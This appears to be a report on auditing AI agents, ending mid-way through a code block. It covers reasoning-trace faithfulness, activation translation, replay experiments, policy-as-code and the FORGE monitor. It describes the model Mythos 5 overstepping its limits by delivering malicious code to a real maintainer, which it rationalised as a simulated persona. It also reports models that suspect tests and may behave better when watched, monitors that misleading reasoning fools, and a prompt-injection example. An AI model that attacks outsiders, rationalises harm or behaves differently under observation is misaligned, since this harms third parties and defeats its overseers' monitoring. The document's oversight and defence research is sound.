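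Mythos 5's written reasoning did contain an explanation, which was that the people it was attacking were "personas", meaning characters that the designers of the exercise had made up. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how the model reached this conclusion, using the full text of its reasoning rather than a summary. In one common argument, the model concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it is no evidence either way.

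Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted them in several models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from the same company. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas poor judgement alone should sometimes produce errors in the other direction. They therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that allows the task to continue shapes the argument for it.

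This kind of reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on reading it. Anthropic found that, in an earlier incident, its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. Monitors that judge only the actions avoid this problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues also reran the situation in simulation with several models. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went ahead with the attack contained written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When an attack run contained no such reasoning, the model may not have considered harm at all, or it may have done so without writing anything down, and the text looks the same in both cases.

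Even so, the investigators write that reading the models' reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident. It showed them which plans Mythos 5 had considered and what it took the targets to be. Auditors can likewise use written reasoning as a source of hypotheses to test against other evidence.

### Checking whether the evidence supports each step

An auditor could also check whether each written step follows from what the agent had seen. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a system that builds this check into the agent. SAVER breaks the reasoning into steps, and an auditing component looks for six types of fault, such as circular reasoning or a missing assumption. The system then edits only the faulty steps and repeats the audit. The agent cannot act on the reasoning or store it in memory until the audit finds no more faults.

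They call a step unfaithful if its support from the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence falls below a threshold. A whole trace gets the share of its steps that fail:

U(τ) = (number of steps with support below ε) / (number of steps)

This property differs from the one in the hint experiments. Suppose the email agent from the earlier example writes that the address is in the customer's file, which is true, but sends the email because of a planted instruction. Every written step has support, so U is zero, although the text omits the cause. Conversely, an agent can act on exactly the reasoning it wrote down even though the evidence never justified that reasoning. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly answers "Animorphs" by relying on an unverified guess that presupposes the answer.

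A support check would still have been useful in the July incident, because the argument from the file for coding assistants fails it. On question-answering tasks, SAVER also made small models somewhat more accurate. With an 8-billion-parameter model, exact answers on one benchmark rose from 38.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 43.7% with SAVER. But a company that runs such a system should keep the original reasoning as well as the repaired version. Otherwise an investigator won't be able to see what the agent first concluded.

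### Translating internal activity into text

A language model turns the words it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it processes to produce more words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning activations into readable text, which could in principle reveal something that a model computed but did not write.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models for this. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together so that the descriptions come to allow a closer reconstruction. The training doesn't require correct descriptions, which nobody has.

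A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry information about the activation, but it may be false when read as ordinary English, because the training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the decoded text can contain false claims and changes with the network layer being read. It recommends confirming a recurring theme by other means before treating it as an audit finding. It also warns against training models to have harmless-looking translations, since a model might learn to produce them without changing its behaviour.

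Tools of this kind have already found things that written reasoning left out. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, though it hadn't written this down. This matters to an auditor because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

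By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had reorganised its work around such uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors built on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

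Lindsey also explains that the work has become urgent because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models need to write less, the argument that long tasks force them to write out their reasoning gets weaker.

A company investigating its own agent can't read the model's activations if it rents the model from a developer, because reading them requires access to the model's internals. The developer can recompute the activations later, but only if it still has the same version of the model and the log preserves the exact text the model read and wrote.

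Even an accurate translation of the agent's activations would not show whether the information in them affected its action. For example, the translation might show that the email agent represented the address as belonging to a stranger when it acted. To find out whether that representation affected the action, an investigator would have to change it and see whether the action changes too.

### When the computation is the trace

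Some agents choose an action by calculating a score for each option from beliefs and preferences that people can read. Classical planning programs work this way, and so do agents based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston. An active-inference agent has a model of how hidden facts produce what it observes, and updates its beliefs about those facts with the rules of probability. Its preferences are also probabilities, with a high number for an outcome it should bring about and a low one for an outcome it should avoid. For each possible action it computes the expected free energy, which can be written as

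G(a) = expected cost of the outcomes − expected information gain

where the cost of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its preferred probability. The agent favours the action with the lowest G, so it prefers actions that lead to good outcomes and actions that settle its uncertainty.

Suppose the email agent worked like this. It believes with probability 0.8 that the address on file belongs to the customer, and with probability 0.2 that it belongs to somebody else. The company has set these preferences:

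| Outcome | Preferred probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms receipt | 0.7999 | 0.22 |
| The message is still waiting | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| A stranger complains | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

The agent can send the email now, ask a clerk who always knows the owner of an address, or hold the message and do nothing. If it sends, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 9.21, or about 2.02. Asking and holding both leave the message waiting, which gives a loss of 1.61.

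Information gain measures how much uncertainty an action removes. The agent's uncertainty about the owner is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. Asking the clerk removes all of it, and holding removes none. Sending also removes all of it if a confirmation or a complaint always follows.

| Action | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send now | 2.02 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| Ask the clerk | 1.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
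| Hold | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.61 |

The agent asks the clerk. The table is the trace, and it is faithful because the agent made its choice by computing these numbers. (Many active-inference agents choose at random with odds that favour a low G, in which case the log also needs the random draw.)

An auditor can also use this trace to calculate what the agent would have done with a different belief. If the belief had been 0.99 instead of 0.8, G would have been 0.26 for sending and 1.55 for asking, and the agent would have sent the email. The two values are equal at a belief of about 0.85, so with these preferences the agent will send customer data even when the address has almost a 15% chance of being wrong. A company that finds this risk unacceptable knows which number to change. A language model's written reasoning doesn't support this kind of calculation.

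### How far "explainable by design" holds

*Designing Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Active Inference* (Albarracin et al., 2023) is a main source for the claim that agents of this kind are explainable by design. It proposes an architecture built around an explicit model with several levels, in which the higher levels track the factors behind the agent's own decisions. The model's structure is intended to be something people can read and audit. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper includes no experiment in which an auditor tries to explain an agent's decision.

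The claim that a reasoning trace shows why the agent acted means both that the trace reflects how the agent made its choice and that a person can understand it. The trace will reflect the choice as long as the software implements the design correctly. Whether a person can understand it needs testing, and depends on how large the world model is and whether its parts correspond to things people have names for.

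AXIOM, which Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues presented in 2025, learns to play simple video games from pixels. It divides the image into objects, sorts them into types and learns how they move and what happens when they collide, adding new parts to its model as it meets new situations. It chooses each move by simulating many possible sequences of actions and scoring them by expected reward and information gain. On ten games, with 10,000 steps of play each, it matched or outperformed two strong deep-learning systems while using far fewer parameters.

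A person can inspect AXIOM's objects and patterns of motion, which isn't possible with an ordinary neural network. But these are coloured shapes and statistical clusters, not concepts like customers and approvals. A full derivation of one move also includes all the simulated futures used to choose it, so even an exact trace can be too hard to follow. The researchers measured game scores, not whether an outsider could use the model to explain a bad move. Separate experiments are needed to measure how well people judge agents' logs.

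Systems that use a language model to build the explicit part come closer to business records. In *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired simulated factories with hidden faults and had old maintenance logs to learn from. One log might record that machine B stopped when A failed, and another that C stopped when B failed. A language model uses such cases to propose general rules in the vocabulary of an ontology, such as a rule about how a fault in one machine affects the machine it supplies. A symbolic program admits a rule only if it fits the ontology, cites the logs it came from and passes further tests.

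When a machine stalls, the language model proposes a hypothesis about the cause and lists conditions that should hold if the hypothesis is right. The program compares each condition with current readings. A single contradicted condition refutes the hypothesis. If every condition holds, the program marks the hypothesis as confirmed, and if some readings are missing, the hypothesis stays open. A repair that needs an explanation can go ahead only if the hypothesis behind it is confirmed. An auditor could therefore trace a repair to a hypothesis, the hypothesis to a rule, and the rule to particular maintenance logs.

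The approach also worked well as engineering. The strongest competing method overall, IfR, keeps its rules in ordinary language.

| Plant size | Repaired by OntoAct | Repaired by IfR | Wrong repairs per task, OntoAct | Wrong repairs per task, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

OntoAct repaired every fault in the medium plants when it used a stronger language model. But symbolic checks don't guarantee such results. NeSyC, which also checks actions against formal rules, repaired no faults at any scale, though it also made no wrong repairs. In a different environment, Lee and colleagues found that NeSyC had learned conditions so restrictive that the agent mostly waited.

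In OntoAct, "confirmed" means only that the readings fit the hypothesis, so the agent still makes some wrong repairs. The evaluation counts repairs, turns and mistakes. Like the work on AXIOM, it measures how well the agent performs but does not test the audit that the agent's records seem to permit.

### When a language model supplies the beliefs

The email agent's calculation started from a belief of 0.8, but its trace does not show where that number came from. In a small, closed domain, it might come from counting past cases, but in an office it most likely comes from a language model's estimate based on reading the correspondence.

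Suppose someone planted a sentence in one of those messages stating that the address is correct, and the language model raises its estimate to 0.99. The calculation then favours sending the email. The trace accurately records the belief, the preferences and the resulting scores, and each step in it is valid. But the step that caused the disclosure, from the messages to the estimate, took place inside a neural network. To explain that step, an investigator must again rely on written reasoning and translated activations.

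Language models can also affect the choice through the options they propose. If the model never suggests asking the clerk, the calculation compares only sending and holding. With a belief of 0.8, sending wins by 1.52 to 1.61, and the trace doesn't show that a better option existed. OntoAct has the same weakness. In the medium plants, the true fault was among the language model's candidates in 32 of 36 tasks. In the other four, the checking program could not confirm the true fault because the model had not proposed it.

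The explicit part is still useful because it narrows the investigation to a few inputs. An investigator who knows that the decision depended on one number can look for the messages that influenced it. The company can also rely less on the language model by taking the belief from a record where possible. If the knowledge graph links the address to the customer and names the person who entered the link, an auditor can check that entry, whereas an estimate of 0.99 gives them nothing comparable to check.

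### Replaying a run with a fact changed

Investigators can test a stated reason by restoring the situation in which the agent acted, changing a fact that supposedly mattered, and letting the agent continue. If the fact was the reason, the behaviour should change. For the email agent with the explicit calculation, this test takes one line of arithmetic and gives an exact answer. For a language model, they must restore the text it had read, run it many times because its output varies, and prevent its actions from affecting the outside world.

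Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the July incident. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited it into versions in which the model had come across different information earlier in the run. They started two branches from each edited summary. In one, Mythos 5 continued its task for up to 50 turns while a program without internet access made up realistic responses to its tool calls. In the other, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

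The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

The replay counts against what an investigator would have concluded from the model's answers alone or from its original reasoning alone. When questioned about the edited situation, Mythos 5 gave answers suggesting that it knew it should not attack and would stop. Its original reasoning suggested that it attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, and that correcting this mistake would prevent another attack.

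The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming given an explicit prohibition, although developers usually put such limits in the main instructions and not in a summary. But the prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while 16 pieces of information about the victim had stopped none. Mythos 5's conduct therefore seems to have depended much more on what it was told to do than on whether anyone would get hurt.

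The researchers tested random combinations of edits instead of changing one fact at a time, and they averaged the results, so they can't say what any single edit did. The model may also have disbelieved some of the edits, because parts of the original summary contradicted them. In one run, its reasoning discussed the contradiction at length. Its answers in one branch are also not direct evidence of what it took to be true in the other. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to judge such cases correctly when questioned but not while pursuing a difficult task. They call their evidence for the causes relatively indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

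They ran the same test on other models. Six of the seven models compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only the Claude models Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. Anthropic found a similar pattern in separate incidents of its own, where Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

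Replay is also less reliable if the model notices it. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not attack, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so it may have become safer or only better at recognising tests.

The same doubt applies to a broader evaluation, in which the researchers ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The July attack was therefore not unusual behavior for Mythos 5. In the runs where Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, rather than the harm. But the later Claude models also suspected an alignment test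 far more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted that guess, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Mythos 5 had suspected a test without saying so.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes controlled changes of this kind as a routine way to diagnose agents, for example by inserting facts that contradict later inputs, but leaves the benchmark to future work. A company that wants to replay its agents' runs has to prepare before anything goes wrong, by saving the exact instructions, summaries and tool results from each run. It also needs realistic substitutes for the tools and continued access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the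 time a complaint arrives.

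## Turning written policies into rules a machine can check

An auditor can judge whether a policy allowed an action without knowing the agent's reasons, but only if the rule is precise enough to compare with the record. Companies write most of their policies for employees, who use common sense where the text is vague and ask a colleague when that fails. A program can't do either, so whoever turns a policy into machine-checkable rules has to answer every question the text leaves open, and the policy's author may never see those answers.

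### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose a shop's policy contains the sentence "Refund staff may pay small refunds themselves", and the staff pay these refunds through an agent. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), could express the sentence with the rule below, which is simplified from an example in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

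```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.role == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what the request acts on, and the context holds details such as the arguments of the tool call. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. The person who wrote this rule made at least five choices:

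- "Refund staff" became any account with the role "refund-agent". A manager without that label can't pay a refund, and a clerk who changed jobs but kept the label can.
- "Small" became less than 200, so a refund of exactly 200 fails. The rule names no currency.
- The limit applies to each call. Five refunds of 190 to the same customer all pass, although they add up to 950.
- "Pay" became one particular tool. If the agent also has a general payment tool, that tool needs its own rule.
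- "Themselves" suggests that somebody else may approve larger refunds. The rule does not provide for this and simply refuses them.

If the shop's owner meant 200 per customer per day, the code will run without errors and enforce a different policy.

### Rules about one call and rules about a sequence

Cedar decides each request using only the request and the facts supplied with it. It keeps no record of earlier requests, so a daily refund limit works only if other software adds up the day's refunds and supplies the total. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use this workaround for an agent that handles medical records. Their policy requires the user to confirm the patient's identity before the agent changes a record. Software outside Cedar reads the conversation and records whether the user has done so in a yes-or-no field, and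 the Cedar rule refuses the change unless the field is "yes".

The rule then looks precise, but what counts as confirmation depends on the other software. A similar rule requires the user to confirm that they have reviewed the patient's allergies before the agent orders medication. Its field becomes "yes" when an earlier user message matches a pattern that includes words such as "checked" and "none". An auditor therefore has to examine both the rule and the code that sets its field.

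Other policies forbid combinations of steps that would each pass if checked alone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a person who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both in the same workflow.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a language for rules of this kind. A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls and can remember values from one call to the next. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it could look like this:

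```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` stores the result of the first call. `on_invoice` is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the stored invoices. The agent can't make up an amount, pay another vendor or pay before it has read the invoices. Other symbols stand for choice, repetition and subtasks whose steps the agent may interleave.

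The software that enforces the policy tracks every point in the policy that the run could have reached. Suppose the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and it has searched the inbox twice. It may not yet be clear which search belongs to which subtask, so the software keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results. When the agent tries to forward a message, the software drops any possibility in which that message is not an Acme invoice. If none remains, it blocks the call.

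Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Instructions planted in a retrieved document therefore can't influence the policy, unless the user has told the agent to follow that document. But the policy expresses what the user asked for, which may differ from what the company permits. Each policy also applies to only one task, so an auditor needs a saved copy of every one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses fixed rules written in another language, Datalog. These rules can also refer to the messages and approvals that led to an action.

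### How programs check a model's draft

Writing rules by hand is slow. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, used a synthetic policy of 88 rules for MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with medical records, and wrote checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave the same policy to a language model, in these steps:

1. A program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists the actions and fields that a rule may mention.
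2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the policy and drafts Cedar rules.
3. Cedar's own tools look for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. The model gets up to three retries to correct what they find.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the meaning of the rules with the original text and sends back criticism.
5. The finished rules run outside the agent, and no language model takes part in their decisions.

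AWS offers a commercial service that also drafts Cedar rules from plain English and checks them for faults such as granting every request or containing an impossible condition.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) restricts what the model can write. People first prepare a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed", with code that evaluates each one. The model only matches sentences in the policy to conditions and tools. It does this five times. An ordinary program looks for drafts that could not work, and then the system keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.

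One such draft came from a shop's policy that the agent must authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated anyone, so every tool would have stayed blocked. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

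| | Airline policy | Retail policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Drafts that could not work as written | 29 | 7 |
| Rules in the final set | 10 | 5 |

Most of the other drafts were duplicates. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, and 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A more powerful model made two of the same kinds of error, so its drafts still needed checking.

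Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. A language model writes the policy as a Python function p, together with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading itself if no user is available. It then generates tests and corrects the function until it passes them. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove the statement

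{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. For the refund rule, C_pre could be that the amount is a positive number, and C_post that the answer is "deny" whenever the amount is 200 or more. Tests try a few amounts, whereas the proof covers all of them.

But a language model writes both the function and the conditions from the same request. If it takes "small" to mean less than 2,000 in both places, the proof succeeds even if the user meant a different limit. Miculicich and colleagues say the verification is sound only if the user checks the conditions by hand.

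VeriGuard made no errors on a benchmark about which hospital staff may see which data, and was 95% to 97% accurate on one about restricted actions on websites. In a third benchmark, 53.5% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. The first draft of the policy cut this to about 10%, and the validation and testing steps brought it to zero. The proof step came after that, so this experiment couldn't show any further benefit from it.

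VeriGuard still needs a language model while the agent runs, to read the agent's text and fill in the function's arguments. If that model extracts the wrong email recipient, the function will check the wrong person, even though it has been proven correct.

### What the translations left out or got wrong

Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover more of the medical policy than the 23 handwritten checks, but don't give a count. Comments in their rule files divide the policy into 56 points in eight sections, and list rules for only 17 of those points. Four sections have no rules, because they deal with matters such as how the agent presents itself and reasons about a patient.

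The evidence for broader coverage comes from replaying recorded runs through the rules. The rules would have refused at least one call in 42 of 49 runs with adversarial prompts, all from an agent that already had the handwritten checks. They would also have blocked nearly all the ordinary runs that tried to change a record (89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86 in three versions of the experiment). A single rule against changing any record would have blocked at least as many of those runs. The study does not test whether an agent could still do its job under the rules.

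Some of the translations also replace a requirement with something easier to measure. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a limit of 50 results per query, so a query for 50 unnecessary records passes. The requirement to use patient data only for patient care became a check that the "purpose" field contains the words "patient care", and the agent fills in that field itself.

NOMOS drew candidate rules from six of the eight sections of its airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of its retail policy. Two retail clauses that it missed cover where a refund may go and whether a customer may exchange an item for an identical one. When Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules, 21 of the 40 retail violations that the rules failed to catch were violations of these two clauses.

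NOMOS also mistranslated two clauses. An airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights, and NOMOS turned this into a ban on using the flight-update tool for those bookings. But customers also need that tool to move to a better cabin on the same flights, which another clause allows. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. This rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old runs, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

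Accuracy depends heavily on how a policy is worded. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on requests to change people's access rights. Several were nearly perfect on simple requests that needed no context, but accuracy fell as the wording became more abstract. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translated access policies into Rego, another policy language. Of the policies the system accepted, 95.3% compiled. The resulting code passed 98.9% of the negative tests but only 82.2% of the positive ones. The system also generated those tests, so misreading a policy could affect both the rule and its test.

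### Coverage and faithfulness to the source

Two checks address these failures. The coverage check tests whether every requirement in the policy has a rule, and it would catch the missing refund clause. The check for faithfulness to the source, which is separate from the faithfulness of a reasoning trace, tests whether every rule has a requirement behind it, and it would catch the ban on cabin upgrades. A translation needs both checks, because an empty set of rules is faithful but omits every requirement, and a set that forbids everything covers every prohibition but also bans what the policy allows.

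To check coverage, a program or a person splits the policy into single statements and looks for a rule that expresses each one. Checking faithfulness means starting from each rule and looking for text that supports it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a report that scores a translation from 0 to 1 on each measure and links the rules to the statements that support them. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) presents a system that translates each rule back into an English sentence and asks a language model whether the original sentence states that rule. A person reviews the doubtful cases. The model receives the original sentence and the two before it, so it could easily miss an exception in a later section.

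Neither check proves that the rules match what the policy's author intended, because a sentence can support more than one rule. The airline policy in the NOMOS experiments requires the customer's confirmation before a change. Suppose the agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes" once. An agent without enforced rules broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something if each change needs its own confirmation, but in 36.8% if one "yes" covers the whole list. Both rules come from the same requirement and cover it, so only the airline can say which it meant. An auditor would report nearly twice as many violations under the first rule as under the second.

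The person or program that checks a translation can also make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues compared their airline rules with a set they had written by hand. The handwritten set matched all 228 refusals in the comparison, but it contained the same error about cabin upgrades.

*AutoCedar* (2026) avoids this problem in its tests by starting with formal specifications and having a language model rewrite them as ordinary requirements, so the correct translation is known in advance. But a real policy starts as text, and its author may never have considered the cases that a formal rule has to decide. The shop's owner, for example, may not have thought about five refunds in a row.

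Concrete cases are a better way to find out what a policy's author wants. The telecoms company's managers might overlook an inverted condition in a rule, but they would notice a list of 47 refused payment requests. It also helps to store the original sentence with each rule, as both NOMOS and the Cedar pipeline do in some form. An auditor who finds a violation can then check whether the agent broke the policy or only a bad translation of it.

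### When a condition needs judgement

Hong and colleagues classified the safety and security requirements in three agent benchmarks and concluded that fixed rules could enforce 74% of them. They caution that the requirements are plausible policies, not a survey of what companies use. Some of the remaining requirements concern tone or common sense, which a program can't judge by comparing fields.

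*Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto's position paper for an AAAI 2026 workshop, proposes giving an agent both kinds of rule. In one example, a company's finance chief lets an agent approve spending if the company has at least six months of runway, the time until its cash runs out, but the agent must not rely on optimistic forecasts when the runway is under eight months. The agent proposes spending $50,000 on marketing and gives the runway as 6.2 months, "based on Q3 projections".

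The proposal passes the numerical test because 6.2 is more than 6. But the 6.2 figure comes from a forecast, and the finance chief has forbidden optimistic forecasts. In Haryanto's design, a language model then checks the justification, flags the problem and sends the proposal to the finance chief.

Even the numerical rule does not specify whether to measure the runway before or after the purchase. If the company uses up b dollars a month, spending $50,000 shortens the runway by 50,000/b months. If b is less than 250,000, the purchase would bring the runway below six months.

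A company can make part of the semantic rule structural by recording more information. Armesto and Kolb treat the evidence an agent may use as a separate part of its authorisation, so a good answer based on forbidden evidence is still unauthorised. In their example of rebooking a business trip, the agent may use only the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. The finance records could similarly label each figure as an observation or a forecast, and a program could then reject all forecasts when the runway is under eight months. That would be stricter than the original rule, which forbids only optimistic forecasts and so still requires judgement about which ones are optimistic.

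The email case has the same difficulty. A program can search a message for names and account numbers, but the phrase "the only dentist in the village" identifies someone without using either. A language model could recognise this and so enforce a rule that would otherwise depend entirely on the agent choosing to follow it.

The judging model has to read text that an attacker may have written, and that text can mislead it. Haryanto limits the damage by letting the model block an action that passed the fixed rules but not approve one that failed them. Sapien works similarly and asks the model narrow questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. The model sees only the email and the document. If an attacker fools it, the fixed rules still determine who may receive the email.

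This still leaves a large gap. Tiffany and colleagues examined which attacks their policies would allow if an attacker controlled the agent and fooled every judging model. In both of their benchmarks, over 80% of those attacks depended on questions of meaning that fixed rules couldn't decide, usually about the content of a file or message.

Judging models also make mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. In one of Sapien's tests, the model rejected a legitimate change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 of their agents' actions. It disagreed with their rule-based checker on 77, and in 30 of those cases the records showed the model had the facts wrong. For example, it counted some bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation period. Newer models probably make fewer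 such errors, but a program can compare two times without error.

VeriGuard's experiments are more favourable to judging models. A model that read the policy and judged each action also stopped every attack, though with Gemini 2.5 Flash the agents finished only 40.2% of their tasks, against 63.3% with VeriGuard. But that version of VeriGuard also told the agent which rule it had broken and let it make a new plan. When VeriGuard only blocked the offending action, agents finished 38.1%. The difference may therefore come mostly from the feedback and replanning rather than from replacing the model's judgement with code. Haryanto has not built the proposed system, and lists the reliability of the judging model as an open question.

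A condition judged by a model gives an auditor weaker evidence than a structural one. Anyone with the rule and the recorded fields can recheck a structural condition, such as whether 6.2 is at least 6. To review a model's judgement, an auditor needs the saved inputs and the same model version, as when replaying a run. The model may still answer differently the second time, because its output can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, as Yu and colleagues note.

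## Checking each action before it takes effect

Once a company has rules that a program can check, it needs a reference monitor to apply them to every action before it takes effect. The idea goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and Sterling's meta-agent is a recent example.

Companies also use cruder controls. They can tell the model never to reveal confidential information, but the model may not comply. They can forbid all email to outsiders, which stops leaks but also prevents much of the agent's work. They can check each call separately, but a single call often lacks the necessary information. For example, an email summarising a public document is harmless, but the same call is dangerous if the text comes from a confidential file and the agent is following instructions in a stranger's document. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the agent had read before it wrote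 the email.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that tracks this. Their paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, gives enough detail to follow one decision from start to finish.

### The event graph

FORGE treats a run as a set of events, which are messages, tool calls and tool results. An event is an action if it affects the outside world or is sensitive for another reason. A candidate action is one that an agent has requested but the monitor has not yet released. FORGE makes no assumptions about how the agent arrived at the request.

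The happens-before relation, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978, connects the events. If v and w are events, v ≺ w means that v came before w and may have influenced it. The relation has three sources:

- Each agent's own events follow the order in which the agent produced them.
- A message comes before everything its recipient produces after receiving it.
- A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before any event that uses it.

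The relation also holds along any chain of these links. If no chain connects two events, neither could have influenced the other through the recorded channels, even if one has an earlier timestamp. This matters when several agents work at once, because someone reading only the order of log entries would infer influences that never existed.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary back. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address.

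| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent |
| v1 | The user asks for the summary |
| v2 | The agent asks to read the supplier's document |
| v3 | The file system returns the document, including the planted instruction |
| v4 | The agent asks to read a sensitive internal file |
| v5 | The file system returns the sensitive file |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outside address |

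FORGE stores the run as a graph, with an arrow from each event to every event that directly depends on it. It records a model's output as depending on every message in the model's input, because it cannot determine which ones the model used. The graph therefore shows possible influence. For example, v4 depends on v3 because the agent had read the supplier's document before it asked for the internal file. Unnecessary arrows can make the monitor too strict, while missing arrows leave out part of the run that the monitor needs to check.

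Some rules depend entirely on the order of events. In one demonstration, a coding assistant could publish code only after a security scan had covered every recent edit. A scan covered only the edits that came before it in the graph. The assistant wrote a search function with a security flaw that the ordinary tests did not detect, and FORGE blocked its attempt to publish. The assistant then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and repaired the code before publishing it.

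### From facts to a refusal

Before each decision, FORGE turns the relevant part of the graph into facts. These describe events, dependencies and the organisation, including which files are sensitive and who has approved what. The relevant facts about v6 are that it is an email to an outsider and that it depends on v3, which brought in outside content, and v5, which returned a sensitive file.

The policy is written in Datalog, a rule language from database research. Each rule has a conclusion to the left of the sign `:-` and conditions to the right, with commas meaning "and". With the names changed for readability, the policy for this example is:

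```
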